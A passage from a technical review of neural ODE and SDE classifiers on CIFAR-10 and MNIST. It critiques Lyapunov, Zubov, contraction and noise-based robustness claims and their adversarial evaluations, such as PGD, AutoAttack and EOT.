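The Lyapunov function is half the squared distance to $h^*$. Training finds $h^*$ by starting from the network's own final state and taking three gradient steps that lower the classification loss. It also adds random noise to the extracted features, with a norm up to 1.2 times that of the features, and penalises violations of the condition along the resulting trajectories.

The theory contains a contradiction: it assumes that $f$ is Lipschitz, but it also requires trajectories from different starting states to meet at $h^*$ by the deadline. Distinct trajectories never meet when $f$ is Lipschitz, as in the argument for TisODE. A Lipschitz network can at best get close to $h^*$ by the deadline, so the penalty cannot be zero throughout any neighbourhood of the target.

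The robustness theorem has a smaller problem. It states that the output for a perturbed image ends up within $(\gamma\nu)^\mu L_\psi$ of the label. Here $\gamma$ is a free constant above 1, $L_\psi$ is the Lipschitz constant of the output layer, and $\nu$ solves

$$\alpha_1\nu^{\mu+1}+\alpha_2\nu^{\mu-1}=L\rho$$

The theorem defines $\rho$ as a limit on the squared distance between the two images, so the Lipschitz argument gives a disturbance of $L\sqrt\rho$. For images 0.1 apart, the disturbance stated in the theorem is ten times too small. As with LyaNet, $L$ includes the feature extractor's sensitivity, and training does not control it.

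With random Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, FxTS-Net kept 56.04% accuracy, compared with 51.58% for a plain neural ODE and 48.62% for a ResNet-18. Gradient masking cannot produce this gain, but it may come from the noise that FxTS-Net adds to its features during training rather than from its convergence deadlines.

The adversarial results are much less credible. Under PGD at 8/255, the undefended ResNet-18 kept 62.42% accuracy and FxTS-Net 63.97%. FGSM at the same radius left the ResNet-18 with only 50.61%, so the single-step attack did more damage than the multi-step one (sign 1). The basic iterative method (BIM), essentially PGD without a random starting point, lowered FxTS-Net's accuracy from 83.79% on clean images to 80.85% at 8/255 and 80.04% at 16/255, so it hardly worked.

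### Zubov-Net

LyaNet and FxTS-Net choose their Lyapunov functions by formula and then try to make the dynamics fit. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Zubov-Net*, argue that this can enforce stability where it hurts accuracy and fail to enforce it elsewhere. They learn the Lyapunov functions together with the dynamics, and try to make the region each function prescribes for a class match the actual region of attraction.

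The link between the two regions is a theorem by Zubov. It uses a function $W$ that is 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at the boundary of a region. The region is exactly the region of attraction if and only if, inside it,

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\Phi(h)\,\big(1-W(h)\big)$$

for some continuous function $\Phi$ that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. For the earlier example $dz/dt=-z+z^3$, the choice $W=z^2$ and $\Phi=2z^2$ satisfies the equation, and $W<1$ describes precisely the interval from $-1$ to 1. An ordinary Lyapunov inequality would be satisfied on any smaller interval around 0 as well. The equation singles out the full region, which makes it useful for training.

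Zubov-Net gives each class $i$ one fixed target $c_i$, spread out in the same way as SODEF's class vectors. A neural network computes a convex function $V_i$ that is zero at $c_i$, and Zubov-Net transforms it into the Lyapunov function $W_i=1-e^{-V_i}$. The classifier picks the class with the smallest $W_i$ at the end time.

Training adds three terms to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

- **The classification term** makes $W_i$ small for the correct class and large for the others.
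- **The consistency loss** is the squared violation of Zubov's equation. Five gradient steps look for states where the violation is large, and training then reduces it there.
- **The separation loss** takes points on the boundary of each class's region and pushes them away from the other classes' targets.

### The certified radius and its premise

The 2026 revision of the paper derives a perturbation size that provably cannot change the classification. Let $h_x(0)$ be the features of a correctly classified image $x$ with label $y$. A change of size $\|\delta\|$ in the image moves the features by at most $L_\phi\|\delta\|$, where $L_\phi$ is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor. This changes $W_y$ by at most $L_WL_\phi\|\delta\|$. The perturbed features therefore remain inside the region $W_y<1$ whenever $\|\delta\|$ is below

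$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{1-W_y(h_x(0))}{L_W\,L_\phi}$$

If the consistency loss is exactly zero, the region $W_y<1$ is the true region of attraction of $c_y$, so the perturbed trajectory stays inside it and converges to the right target.

The architecture cannot meet this premise, because its consistency loss can never be zero. Since $V_i$ is finite at every state, $W_i=1-e^{-V_i}$ is always below 1, and the region prescribed for each class is the entire state space. But Luo and colleagues also prove that zero consistency loss makes the regions of different classes disjoint, which is impossible if two or more classes each have the entire space as their region. During training, the boundary sampler avoids the problem by searching for states where $W_i$ equals a chosen value, which must be below 1. The resulting regions are limited in size, but they are not the regions in the proof.

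In the experiments, the consistency loss settles near 0.03. If this is an average of squared violations, the typical violation is about 0.17. Near the boundary of a region, Zubov's equation requires $dW/dt$ to approach zero from below, so even a small error can make it positive and let a state leave the region. An attacker would target those states. Luo and colleagues leave the case where the loss is only approximately minimised to future work.

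Even if the premise holds, the radius could be tiny. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. If $W_y=0.2$, certifying that change requires $L_WL_\phi$ to be below 0.46, so the extractor and the Lyapunov function together must shrink distances by more than half. A ResNet-18 trained without a limit on its Lipschitz constant is very unlikely to do this. The paper's tables give accuracy under attack but no certified accuracy. FI-ODE, a related design from a group that overlaps with LyaNet's, was built for certification.

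### Three papers, three different baselines

The same two baselines appear in all three papers, with very different scores. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255.

| Reported in | ResNet-18 | LyaNet | FxTS-Net | Zubov-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LyaNet* | 23.56% | 41.03% | not tested | not tested |
| *FxTS-Net* | 62.42% | 61.70% | 63.97% | not tested |
| *Zubov-Net* | 52.48% | 55.23% | 56.36% | 59.94% |

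LyaNet leads the ResNet-18 by 17 points in its own paper and by under three points in *Zubov-Net*, but trails it slightly in *FxTS-Net*. All three evaluations share a public code base, and none trained these networks on attacked images. The attack is therefore the most likely reason that the ResNet-18's score more than doubled, and a ranking based on such an attack is weak evidence of robustness.

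### Reading the Zubov-Net tables

Zubov-Net's evaluation is broader than those of LyaNet and FxTS-Net. It includes Jitter, a variant of PGD whose loss rescales the class scores, and its 2026 revision adds Square, AutoAttack and the transfer attack VNI. Luo and colleagues ran the gradient attacks in the upper part of this table with ten iterations, except FGSM, which takes one step. All the figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10.

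| Attack | Radius | ResNet-18 | LyaNet | Zubov-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.11% | 88.34% | 91.29% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 39.66% | 49.30% | 56.83% |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 30.99% | 48.08% | 53.77% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 52.48% | 55.23% | 59.94% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 51.97% | 55.16% | 59.37% |
| APGD | 8/255 | 50.43% | 53.08% | 58.03% |
| APGD | 16/255 | 50.23% | 52.37% | 57.81% |
| Jitter | 8/255 | 18.30% | 30.28% | 44.87% |
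| Jitter | 16/255 | 6.90% | 20.55% | 37.78% |
| VNI (transfer) | 16/255 | not tested | 22.87% | 23.11% |
| Square | 16/255 | not tested | 16.15% | 24.91% |
| AutoAttack | 16/255 | not tested | 4.32% | 6.84% |

The ResNet-18 column is the best place to start, because a normally trained ResNet-18 should have no accuracy left at 8/255, as the test by Amini and colleagues showed. Here it keeps 52.48%, and doubling the radius lowers that by only half a point (sign 3). A mistake in the pixel scale could make the radius smaller than stated. That could explain a high score but not such a small drop, since doubling the radius from 1/255 to 2/255 lowered accuracy by 44 points in Amini and colleagues' test.

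This column also shows that the ODE solver is not the main reason PGD fails, since PGD also fails on a ResNet-18, which has no solver, adjoint or adaptive steps. Luo and colleagues' comparison of solvers supports this. APGD at 8/255 was almost equally ineffective with both solvers, leaving Zubov-Net with 58.42% accuracy with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.001 and 56.21% with Euler's method at fixed steps of 0.1.

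The cross-entropy loss is probably part of the problem. When Jitter replaces it at 8/255, the ResNet-18's accuracy falls from 52.48% to 18.30%. If the network is so confident that the gradient rounds to zero, PGD does not change the pixel. But this cannot be the full explanation, since FGSM uses the same kind of gradient and reduces accuracy to 30.99% at 16/255. At least a fifth of the test images are therefore misclassified after one step but classified correctly after ten. Something else must have gone wrong in the iterative attacks, and the tables do not show what.

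Zubov-Net's own column has the same defects. FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD at both radii, and accuracy under PGD drops by only 0.57 points when the radius doubles. At 16/255, accuracy is 24.91% under Square, which uses no gradients, but 57.81% under APGD, which does use them (sign 2). VNI crafts its images on other networks, yet it lowers accuracy to 23.11%, less than half the accuracy under a direct PGD attack. The headline scores of nearly 60% are therefore due more to weak attacks than to the network's robustness.

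AutoAttack then reduces the 57.81% to 6.84%. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's untargeted versions of APGD are fast but less effective, while the targeted ones are very effective but require a lot of computation. The gap between APGD and AutoAttack is usually small on a network with sound gradients. It was about two points for the TRADES network behind SODEF, but it is 51 points here. Square accounts for part of this gap, and the gradient attacks with other losses, targeted APGD and FAB, must account for the other 18 points.

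Zubov-Net's remaining lead over LyaNet is 2.52 points under AutoAttack. The difference may be real, and Zubov-Net is also more accurate under Gaussian noise, at 71.06% compared with 67.35% for LyaNet and 68.28% for the ResNet-18. But a network that classifies only 6.84% of attacked images correctly is not robust in practice.

The paper's ablation study, which removes parts of the method one at a time, raises doubts about whether the stability theory produced these gains. Trained with only the classification losses, without the consistency and separation losses, Zubov-Net kept 42.94% accuracy under Jitter at 8/255, compared with 44.87% for the full method and 18.30% for the ResNet-18. Most of the improvement over the ResNet-18 therefore did not require training to enforce Zubov's equation. In another variant, Luo and colleagues strengthened the attraction by letting $W$ fall faster than the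 equation prescribes. The average rate of fall rose from 0.4 to 0.8, but accuracy went down on clean images and under every noise and attack they tried.

### What the architecture adds to TRADES

Luo and colleagues also trained Zubov-Net with TRADES, and it kept 25.81% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255. This is almost four times the score of the version trained on clean images, but adversarial training alone could explain the increase, since an ordinary network trained with TRADES apparently kept 25.13%.

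| Training | Clean | VNI | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 87.90% | 56.04% | 45.33% | 25.13% |
| TRADES with Zubov-Net | 88.81% | 58.43% | 47.24% | 25.81% |

The architecture raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.68 points, or 68 images if the test used all 10,000. Two training runs of the same network can easily differ by that much, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs. The gains under VNI and Square are larger, about two points each, but AutoAttack is the stronger test.

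Even the 25% may be too high for both networks. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues had lower clean accuracy, 84.59%, and its accuracy at 16/255 was only 11.97%. Training on larger perturbations could raise accuracy at that radius, but it would normally lower clean accuracy, and the two networks here have higher accuracy both on clean images and at 16/255. Rerunning AutoAttack on the plain TRADES network with separately written code would show whether the evaluation still overstates robustness, before considering the differential equation.

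## Contractive neural ODEs

The Lyapunov functions behind LyaNet, FxTS-Net and Zubov-Net measure how far a state is from its target. Contraction requires only that any two trajectories move closer together, whether or not there is a target. This suits robustness, which concerns the distance between a clean and a perturbed state, and it gives an explicit numerical bound on that distance.

### The contraction bound

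Let $z$ and $\tilde z$ be two trajectories of the same neural ODE, and let $u=\tilde z-z$ be the gap between them. Its squared length changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|u\|^2 = 2\,u^\top\big(f(\tilde z,t)-f(z,t)\big)=2\,u^\top \bar J\,u$$

where $\bar J$ is the Jacobian of $f$, averaged along the straight line between the two states. For a gap of length 1, the largest possible value of $u^\top M u$ is the logarithmic norm $\mu_2(M)$ from the SONet growth bound, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $M$. If $\mu_2$ of the Jacobian is at most $c$ at every state and time, then

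$$\frac{d}{dt}\|u\|^2\le 2c\,\|u\|^2,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \|u(T)\|\le e^{cT}\,\|u(0)\|$$

The dynamics are contractive if $c$ is negative. Grönwall's inequality has the same form with the Lipschitz constant in place of $c$, but it cannot prove that the gap between two solutions shrinks, because a Lipschitz constant is never negative. For the linear equation whose matrix has rows $(-3,1)$ and $(-1,-3)$, Grönwall's inequality allows the gap to grow by a factor of 23.6 in one unit of time. The matrix's logarithmic norm is $-3$, which proves that the gap shrinks to 5% of its size in that time.

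Contraction is also stricter than the eigenvalue test behind SODEF. The matrix with rows $(-1,5)$ and $(0,-1)$ has both eigenvalues at $-1$, but its logarithmic norm is 1.5. The gap between any two trajectories eventually decays, but some gaps have grown by a factor of 1.91 by $t=1$, and the later decay doesn't help a classifier that reads the state at $t=1$.

### From the pixels to the margin

An attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. If the feature extractor has a Lipschitz constant of 5 and the flow has $c=-2$ and $T=1$, the extractor can enlarge the perturbation to at most 8.7, and the flow then shrinks it to at most 1.18. With a linear classifier that uses orthogonal weight vectors of length 1 for cats and dogs, the difference between the two class scores changes by at most $1.18\sqrt2$, or 1.67. If the cat score exceeds the dog score by more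 than that on a clean image of a cat, no attack of this size can make the model classify it as a dog.

Contraction reduces the required lead (the margin) from 12.3 to 1.67, but it also shrinks the margins themselves. Suppose the features of a cat image and a dog image start 10 apart. After the flow they are at most 1.35 apart, and the two images' margins add up to at most 1.91. At least one image therefore has a margin of at most 0.96, which is less than the required 1.67. Without the flow, that limit would be 7.07 and the required margin 12.3, which have the same ratio.

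In general, let $D$ be the distance between the two images' features before the flow, $L_\phi$ the extractor's Lipschitz constant and $\Delta w$ the difference between the weight vectors. The bound can protect both images only if

$$\|\Delta w\|\,e^{cT}D \;>\; 2\,\|\Delta w\|\,e^{cT}L_\phi\|\delta\|,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad D>2L_\phi\|\delta\|$$

Robustness depends on the margin relative to the sensitivity. A uniform contraction rate reduces both by the same factor, so the contraction factor cancels, as do the classifier's weights. The single number $c$ also does not measure whether a flow contracts more within classes than between them, which would improve robustness.

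### Contraction built into the weights

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, added damping to a Hamiltonian flow. In the version they tested on images, the equation is

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=(S-\gamma I)\big(K^\top\tanh(Kz+b)+\kappa z\big)$$

where $K$ and $b$ are trainable and can vary with time. The second bracket is the gradient of an energy. The fixed skew-symmetric matrix $S$ moves the state along surfaces of equal energy, and the damping $\gamma$ moves it downhill. Their theorem gives a value of $\gamma$, computed from $K$ and $\kappa$, above which the flow is contractive. Training recomputes $\gamma$ after every weight update, so the design enforces contraction instead of merely encouraging it. The theorem does not cover the convolutional layer in front of the ODE block.

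The theorem does not cover the solver either. Zakwan and colleagues used Euler's method with steps of 0.1 and set $\kappa$ to 0.0004. If the largest eigenvalue of $K^\top K$ is 1, for example, the theorem requires $\gamma$ to be about 25. In the directions where the energy curves most, one Euler step multiplies the gap between two trajectories by roughly $1-0.1\times25=-1.5$. The exact flow shrinks this gap, but the Euler step enlarges it by half. Whether this happened in the experiments depends on the trained weights. Zakwan and colleagues leave discretisations that preserve contraction to future work.

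They also left adversarial attacks to future work and tested the network on MNIST only with random noise. The table shows accuracy for eight-layer networks. The undamped network is a Hamiltonian network with $\gamma=0$. The Gaussian noise had a variance of 0.05 or 0.2, and the salt-and-pepper noise turned 5% or 20% of the pixels black or white.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian, 0.05 | Gaussian, 0.2 | Salt and pepper, 5% | Salt and pepper, 20% |
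|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 97.28% | 32.99% | 30.56% | 30.27% | 28.11% |
| Undamped | 95.17% | 60.8% | 49.88% | 61.15% | 45.62% |
| Contractive | 89.01% | 86.33% | 81.85% | 84.22% | 72.18% |

Gradient masking cannot produce these gains, but their size is uncertain. Under the milder Gaussian noise, the undamped network scored 31% with four layers, 61% with eight and 27% with twelve, so chance variation in training probably affects the baselines. The contractive network scored between 81% and 87% at all three depths, but its clean accuracy was five to eight points lower than the ResNet's.

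Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. If a score depends linearly on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, an attacker who moves each pixel by a fixed amount can change the score up to 28 times as much as random noise of the same typical size. The paper's only worst-case measurement comes from a toy problem with six training points in the plane. There, a plain neural ODE classified every point correctly when points moved by up to 0.21, while the contractive one tolerated movements of up to 0.7. This suggests that contraction can lead training to a better-placed decision boundary, and the cancellation in the bound does not rule out that benefit.

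### Contraction as a training penalty

The same group later replaced the built-in constraint with a penalty that also suits convolutional networks. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, considered $dz/dt=\sigma(Wz+b)$ with an activation function whose slope lies between 0.1 and 1. They proved that the flow is contractive if every row $i$ of $W$ satisfies

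$$-\rho-0.2\,W_{ii}-\sum_{j\ne i}\big(|W_{ij}|+|W_{ji}|\big)>0$$

Like SODEF's constraint, this condition requires a negative, dominant diagonal. But it applies to the weights instead of the Jacobian at the training features, so a network that meets it is contractive at every state. The condition is strict because it pairs the diagonal with the smallest slope and the other entries with the largest. With $\rho=2$ and a sum of 1, $W_{ii}$ must be below $-15$. In a convolution with 3-by-3 filters, each diagonal entry is the centre weight of a filter from a channel to itself, so the penalty takes little computation.

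The penalty only encourages contraction, since training can accept violations in exchange for a lower classification loss. Even full compliance would guarantee very little contraction in the experiments, which used $\rho=2$ and an end time of $T=0.1$. The paper gives the contraction factor as $e^{-\rho T}$, but the condition limits $J+J^\top$, which is twice the symmetric part of $J$, so the guaranteed factor is $e^{-\rho T/2} \approx 0.905$, a reduction of less than 10%.

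The measured gains are much larger. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten training runs. Clean accuracy was the same with and without the penalty, 98% on MNIST and 88% on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

| Dataset and test | Plain neural ODE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 65 ± 23% | 94 ± 4% |
| MNIST, PGD, 0.01 | 91 ± 3% | 95 ± 0.4% |
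| MNIST, PGD, 0.03 | 36 ± 11% | 66 ± 4% |
| FashionMNIST, Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 75 ± 4% | 85 ± 1% |
| FashionMNIST, PGD, 0.01 | 62 ± 1% | 71 ± 1% |
| FashionMNIST, PGD, 0.03 | 11 ± 1% | 26 ± 2% |

A 10% reduction in the perturbation cannot account for an increase from 36% to 66%. The penalty more likely helps by preventing the ODE block from amplifying perturbations, which the plain network could do. Zakwan and colleagues also varied $\rho$ from 0.1 to 15 on MNIST and found that average accuracy under noise and FGSM barely changed. If the trained networks met the condition, the guaranteed factor would range from almost 1 down to 0.47, so contraction alone would explain little. Training may have rescaled the classifier's weights to compensate, or the networks may have violated the condition at higher values of $\rho$.

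The attack looks sounder than most in this field. The network took ten Euler steps of 0.01, and training differentiated those steps directly. If PGD did the same, its gradients were free of backward reconstruction errors and unaffected by changing solver steps. PGD did at least as much damage as FGSM (no sign 1), and accuracy fell steeply with the radius (no sign 3). In a transfer test at radius 0.03, PGD images made on the plain network were weaker than a direct attack, as expected, leaving 89.3% accuracy compared with 64.9%. These checks make severe masking unlikely, but the tests included neither AutoAttack nor a query-only attack, so sign 2 remains unchecked.

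The radius is the larger limitation. MNIST papers usually use a radius of 0.3, ten times the largest one here, and the regularised network already loses 20 points between 0.02 and 0.03. The results support the claim that the penalty makes a neural ODE less sensitive to small random and adversarial changes, but they do not show robustness at the usual radius.

### Allowing moderate growth

In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025), De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues argue that full contraction reduces accuracy too much and that a classifier should allow perturbations to grow moderately. They also use $dz/dt=\sigma(Az+b)$, where the slope of $\sigma$ lies between 0.1 and 1. As in the growth bound for SONet, the gap between two solutions grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta}$ over one unit of time, where $\delta$ is the largest value of $\mu_2(DA)$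 over all diagonal matrices $D$ of allowed slopes. Their algorithm looks for the smallest change to a trained $A$ that lowers $\delta$ to a chosen positive target. An inner loop searches for the best direction for a change of fixed size, and an outer loop adjusts the size until $\delta$ reaches the target.

They then freeze the new matrix and retrain the other layers. The norm of the final layer is fixed at 1, so the classifier cannot undo the limit by scaling up its weights. The norms of the earlier layers stay at the values from the first training run, all of them above 1. For the CIFAR-10 network, which has three convolutional layers in front of the ODE block, this gives

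$$\|\text{change in output}\|\le e^{\delta}\,\|A_1\|\,\|A_2\|\,\|A_3\|\,\|\text{change in image}\|$$

Unlike the bounds for SODEF or LyaNet, this bound includes the feature extractor, and the design enforces the factor $e^\delta$. De Marinis and colleagues use the bound to motivate the training method but do not derive a certified radius from it.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 under FGSM. The largest radius, 0.006, is about 1.5/255.

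| Network | Clean | 0.002 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 74.62% | 58.51% | 32.11% |
| With SODEF's final layer only | 74.06% | 57.54% | 30.39% |
| Growth ruled out by design | 75.15% | 63.56% | 41.03% |
| $A$ shifted by a multiple of the identity | 75.13% | 64.10% | 43.30% |
| Smallest change to $A$ | 76.23% | 65.20% | 47.27% |

The third network follows $dz/dt=-A^\top\sigma(Az+b)$, which cannot enlarge any gap, but it is less robust than the last one, which may enlarge gaps. This is possible because a network with larger margins can tolerate more growth. However, the comparison gives the last network an advantage, because De Marinis and colleagues chose $\delta$ by cross-validation separately for each attack size, while a defender has to choose one network without knowing how strong the attack will be. The 76.23% and the 47.27% may therefore come from different networks.

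The evaluation used only FGSM and its Euclidean counterpart, both single-step attacks, and did not include PGD, AutoAttack or any query-only attack. The paper also does not name the solver, so the accuracy of the gradients is unknown. The figures are therefore loose upper limits on robust accuracy. Even so, a single step at a fifth of the usual radius lowers the best network's accuracy by 29 points. The results can still show that the method makes the output less sensitive near clean images, since accuracy falls more slowly as the radius grows.

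The shifted network comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Contractivity of neural ODEs*, they subtracted a multiple of the identity from $A$ during training until the gap between two solutions could not grow. On MNIST under FGSM at radius 0.06, this raised accuracy from 34.3% to 57.69%. They also varied the Euler step, because a long step can undo the contraction of the exact flow. They suggest that contraction weakens at a step of about 0.33, but the longest step gave the highest accuracy at radius 0.06, 63.54% compared with 58.80% for steps of 0.01. The longest step also lowered clean accuracy from 96.99% to 94.72%. It lowered accuracy by about as much at radii up to 0.03, so the attack did hardly any more damage there than with short steps. Either the discretized network remained contractive at the longest step, or its resistance to this attack did not depend on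 contraction.

### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

The contraction bound assumes the worst direction at every moment and the worst state anywhere, but a real perturbation stays near one trajectory. The maximum finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the largest stretching rate along that trajectory:

$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac1T\,\ln\left\|\frac{\partial z(T)}{\partial z(0)}\right\|_2$$

A very small perturbation grows by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda_{\max}T}$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ never exceeds $c$. For the matrix with rows $(-1,5)$ and $(0,-1)$, whose logarithmic norm is 1.5, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 0.65 at $T=1$ and $-0.61$ at $T=10$. It reflects both the early growth and the later decay, while the eigenvalues and the logarithmic norm each reflect only part of this behavior.

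In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer computed this exponent for small networks that separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. They used Euler's method with steps of 0.1 and an end time of 10. The largest exponents formed a ridge that closely followed the decision boundary, where the flow pushes the two classes apart. The network needs some stretching there to separate the classes, so a defence cannot remove all of it.

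Their training penalty averages the exponent over the training points and gives no further reward for pushing an exponent below 0.05. It encourages less stretching near those points but doesn't guarantee it between them. When they applied the penalty to the whole time interval, the exponents of one network fell almost everywhere, but its classification regions hardly changed because the final linear layer compensated for the weaker separation. The cat-and-dog calculation predicts this effect, and Kuehn and Wöhrer warn that a reduced exponent means little unless one also considers the final layer.

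Applying the penalty only to the first two time units had more effect. It widened the strip where the network has low confidence in both classes, and the network still separated the data. Kuehn and Wöhrer describe this as better adversarial robustness, but they ran no attacks. Lower confidence near the boundary could help to detect attacked inputs, but it does not mean that the boundary lies further from the data. An attacker who only wants a wrong label has to cross the boundary, not the whole strip. In two dimensions, testing a fine grid of perturbed points around each test point would show whether robustness improved, without using gradients.

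## Neural stochastic differential equations as a defence

Contractive designs restrict $f$ so that gaps between trajectories shrink. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*, left $f$ unrestricted and added random noise to the trajectory instead. They argued that noise can damp perturbations that the noise-free equation would amplify. The conference version, *How Does Noise Help Robustness?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), repeats the claim. Noise does stabilise some equations in a precise sense, but stability in that sense implies little about a classifier.

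### The diffusion term

A neural stochastic differential equation (neural SDE) has the form

$$dz = f(z,t)\,dt + G(z,t)\,dB$$

The drift $f$ is the learned function of an ordinary neural ODE, and the diffusion term $G$ sets the strength of the noise. $B$ is Brownian motion, a random path that starts at zero and whose change over any interval of length $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $h$, independent of earlier changes. A solver step of length $h$ is an Euler step plus a random kick:

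$$z(t+h) = z(t) + h\,f(z,t) + \sqrt h\;G(z,t)\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. Different choices of $G$ reproduce familiar ways of adding noise to a network:

- If $G$ doesn't depend on the state, the noise is additive, like Gaussian noise after each residual block.
- If $G=\sigma z$, the noise is multiplicative, so larger features receive larger kicks.
- If $G=\sqrt{(1-p)/p}\;f(z,t)$, the noise imitates dropout, which keeps each unit with probability $p$, switches off the rest and divides by $p$. That random factor has mean 1 and variance $(1-p)/p$, and Liu and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

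Their classifier has one convolutional block, the SDE block, average pooling and a linear layer. The noise stays on during classification, unlike ordinary dropout, and the network averages its output over several runs.

### How noise can stabilise an equation

The stability argument is easiest to follow in one dimension, with the equation

$$dX = aX\,dt + sX\,dB$$

In a short step, $X$ is multiplied by $1+ah+s\sqrt h\,\xi$. The logarithm of this factor is about $ah+s\sqrt h\,\xi-\tfrac12 s^2h\,\xi^2$, and $\xi^2$ averages 1. Adding up the steps gives

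$$X(t)=X(0)\,\exp\!\Big(\big(a-\tfrac{s^2}{2}\big)t+s\,B(t)\Big)$$

Brownian motion typically grows like $\sqrt t$, so over long times the first term in the exponent dominates and the growth rate is $a-s^2/2$. With $a=1$, $X$ grows at rate 1 without noise but decays at rate 1 when $s=2$. The same thing happens to a gambler whose stake rises or falls by 50% on each toss of a fair coin. The average factor per toss is 1, but one win and one loss together leave 75% of the stake.

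Liu and colleagues apply this to the gap between a clean and a perturbed trajectory. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the noise is multiplicative, their corollary puts the gap's long-run growth rate at no more than $L-\sigma^2/2$, with probability 1. The gap therefore dies out if $\sigma^2>2L$. (Their introductory example has a slip in the exponent, which makes $\sigma>1$ look sufficient when $a=1$. The correct threshold is 1.41.)

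### Why the stability result says little about labels

The decay rate describes a typical noise path, and rare paths can behave very differently. The average of $X(t)$ grows at rate $a$, exactly as it would without noise, and the average of $X(t)^2$ grows at rate $2a+s^2$. For $a=1$ and $s=2$, these are the figures at $t=1$:

| Size of a gap that started at 1 | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
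| Median | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| Mean | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Root mean square | 2.72 | 20.1 |

In 31% of runs the gap has grown, and in 16% it has grown by more than it would have without noise. The noise leaves the mean unchanged, which is a problem for this defence because the network averages its output over several runs. In a linear network, averaging over enough runs restores all the amplification that the noise removed from a typical run.

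Control theorists often require a moment of the state's size to decay instead. *On robustness, input-to-state stability and backstepping for stochastic differential equations* (2026) proves that $p$-stability, in which the average of the $p$-th power of the state's size decays, still holds under disturbances proportional to the state. In the example above, that average decays only for $p$ below 1/2, so the mean and the mean square do not decay.

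The corollary also assumes that both trajectories follow the same noise path, whereas a deployed network draws fresh noise for every image. With $a=1$ and $s=2$, two runs on the same input differ at $t=1$ by a factor of more than 6.7 half the time, which is far larger than any small perturbation. A proof can still legitimately use a shared path, because if the attacked image got the clean image's label on nearly every noise path, the share of correct runs could hardly change. But to show that the labels agree, the proof would have to compare the gap between the trajectories with the margin between classes, and the corollary contains no margin.

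Multiplicative noise can in fact meet the corollary's condition without changing a single label. The corollary uses one Brownian motion for all features. If the drift is linear, $f=Az$, the solution is the noise-free solution multiplied by one random positive number:

$$z(t)=e^{-\sigma^2t/2+\sigma B(t)}\;e^{At}z(0)$$

A linear classifier without a bias term then multiplies all its class scores by that number, and the highest score stays the highest. An attack that fools the neural ODE therefore also fools the neural SDE, however large $\sigma$ is. The corollary holds for any two starting states, so strong enough noise also draws together the states of a cat image and a dog image. Uniform contraction has the same problem.

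The argument fits the other kinds of noise even less well. Additive noise is the same for both trajectories, so it cancels out of the gap and provides no damping term. For dropout noise with $f=z$, the gap shrinks only if dropout switches off more than two thirds of the units. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add very large noise to a real network, because it would also remove the useful features. For one CIFAR-10 image and its PGD-attacked copy, they found that the gap between hidden states grew more slowly with dropout noise than in the neural ODE, but the corollary does not explain this effect of moderate noise.

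### The original experiments

The experiments used CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The most informative numbers come from images with ordinary defects such as blur, fog and random noise, at five levels of severity. These are the CIFAR-10 results for dropout noise:

| Network | Clean | Mildest defects | Most severe defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 81.63% | 75.89% | 53.02% |
| Noise in training only | 83.60% | 77.02% | 53.81% |
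| Noise in training and testing | 84.55% | 79.07% | 55.99% |

Noise made the network about three points more accurate than the neural ODE in every column, but both lose 28.6 points from clean images to the most severe defects. On Tiny ImageNet, adding noise only during training lowered accuracy slightly at all five levels.

Liu and colleagues report their adversarial attack results as curves, without a table. The networks with multiplicative noise and dropout noise both kept more accuracy under PGD than the neural ODE did. Dropout noise did best, although the corollary covers only multiplicative noise. The attack has a per-pixel limit in the text but a Euclidean limit in the caption. The paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps or mention averaging gradients over noise draws, and there seems to be no later test of this network with averaged gradients.

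Without such a test, the curves could reflect any mixture of three effects:

- noise during training acts as a regulariser and leaves the network with better weights
- noise during the attack makes each gradient unreliable, which is a form of gradient masking
- averaging over noise smooths the prediction, which can remove small pockets of error around an image.

### Attacking a network that draws fresh noise

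The standard remedy for random gradients is EOT, the averaging that the attacks on DiffPure used. It works because, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains, the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. With $m$ noise draws per step, the PGD update becomes

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\nabla_xL\big(f_{\omega_j}(x^t),y\big)\Big)$$

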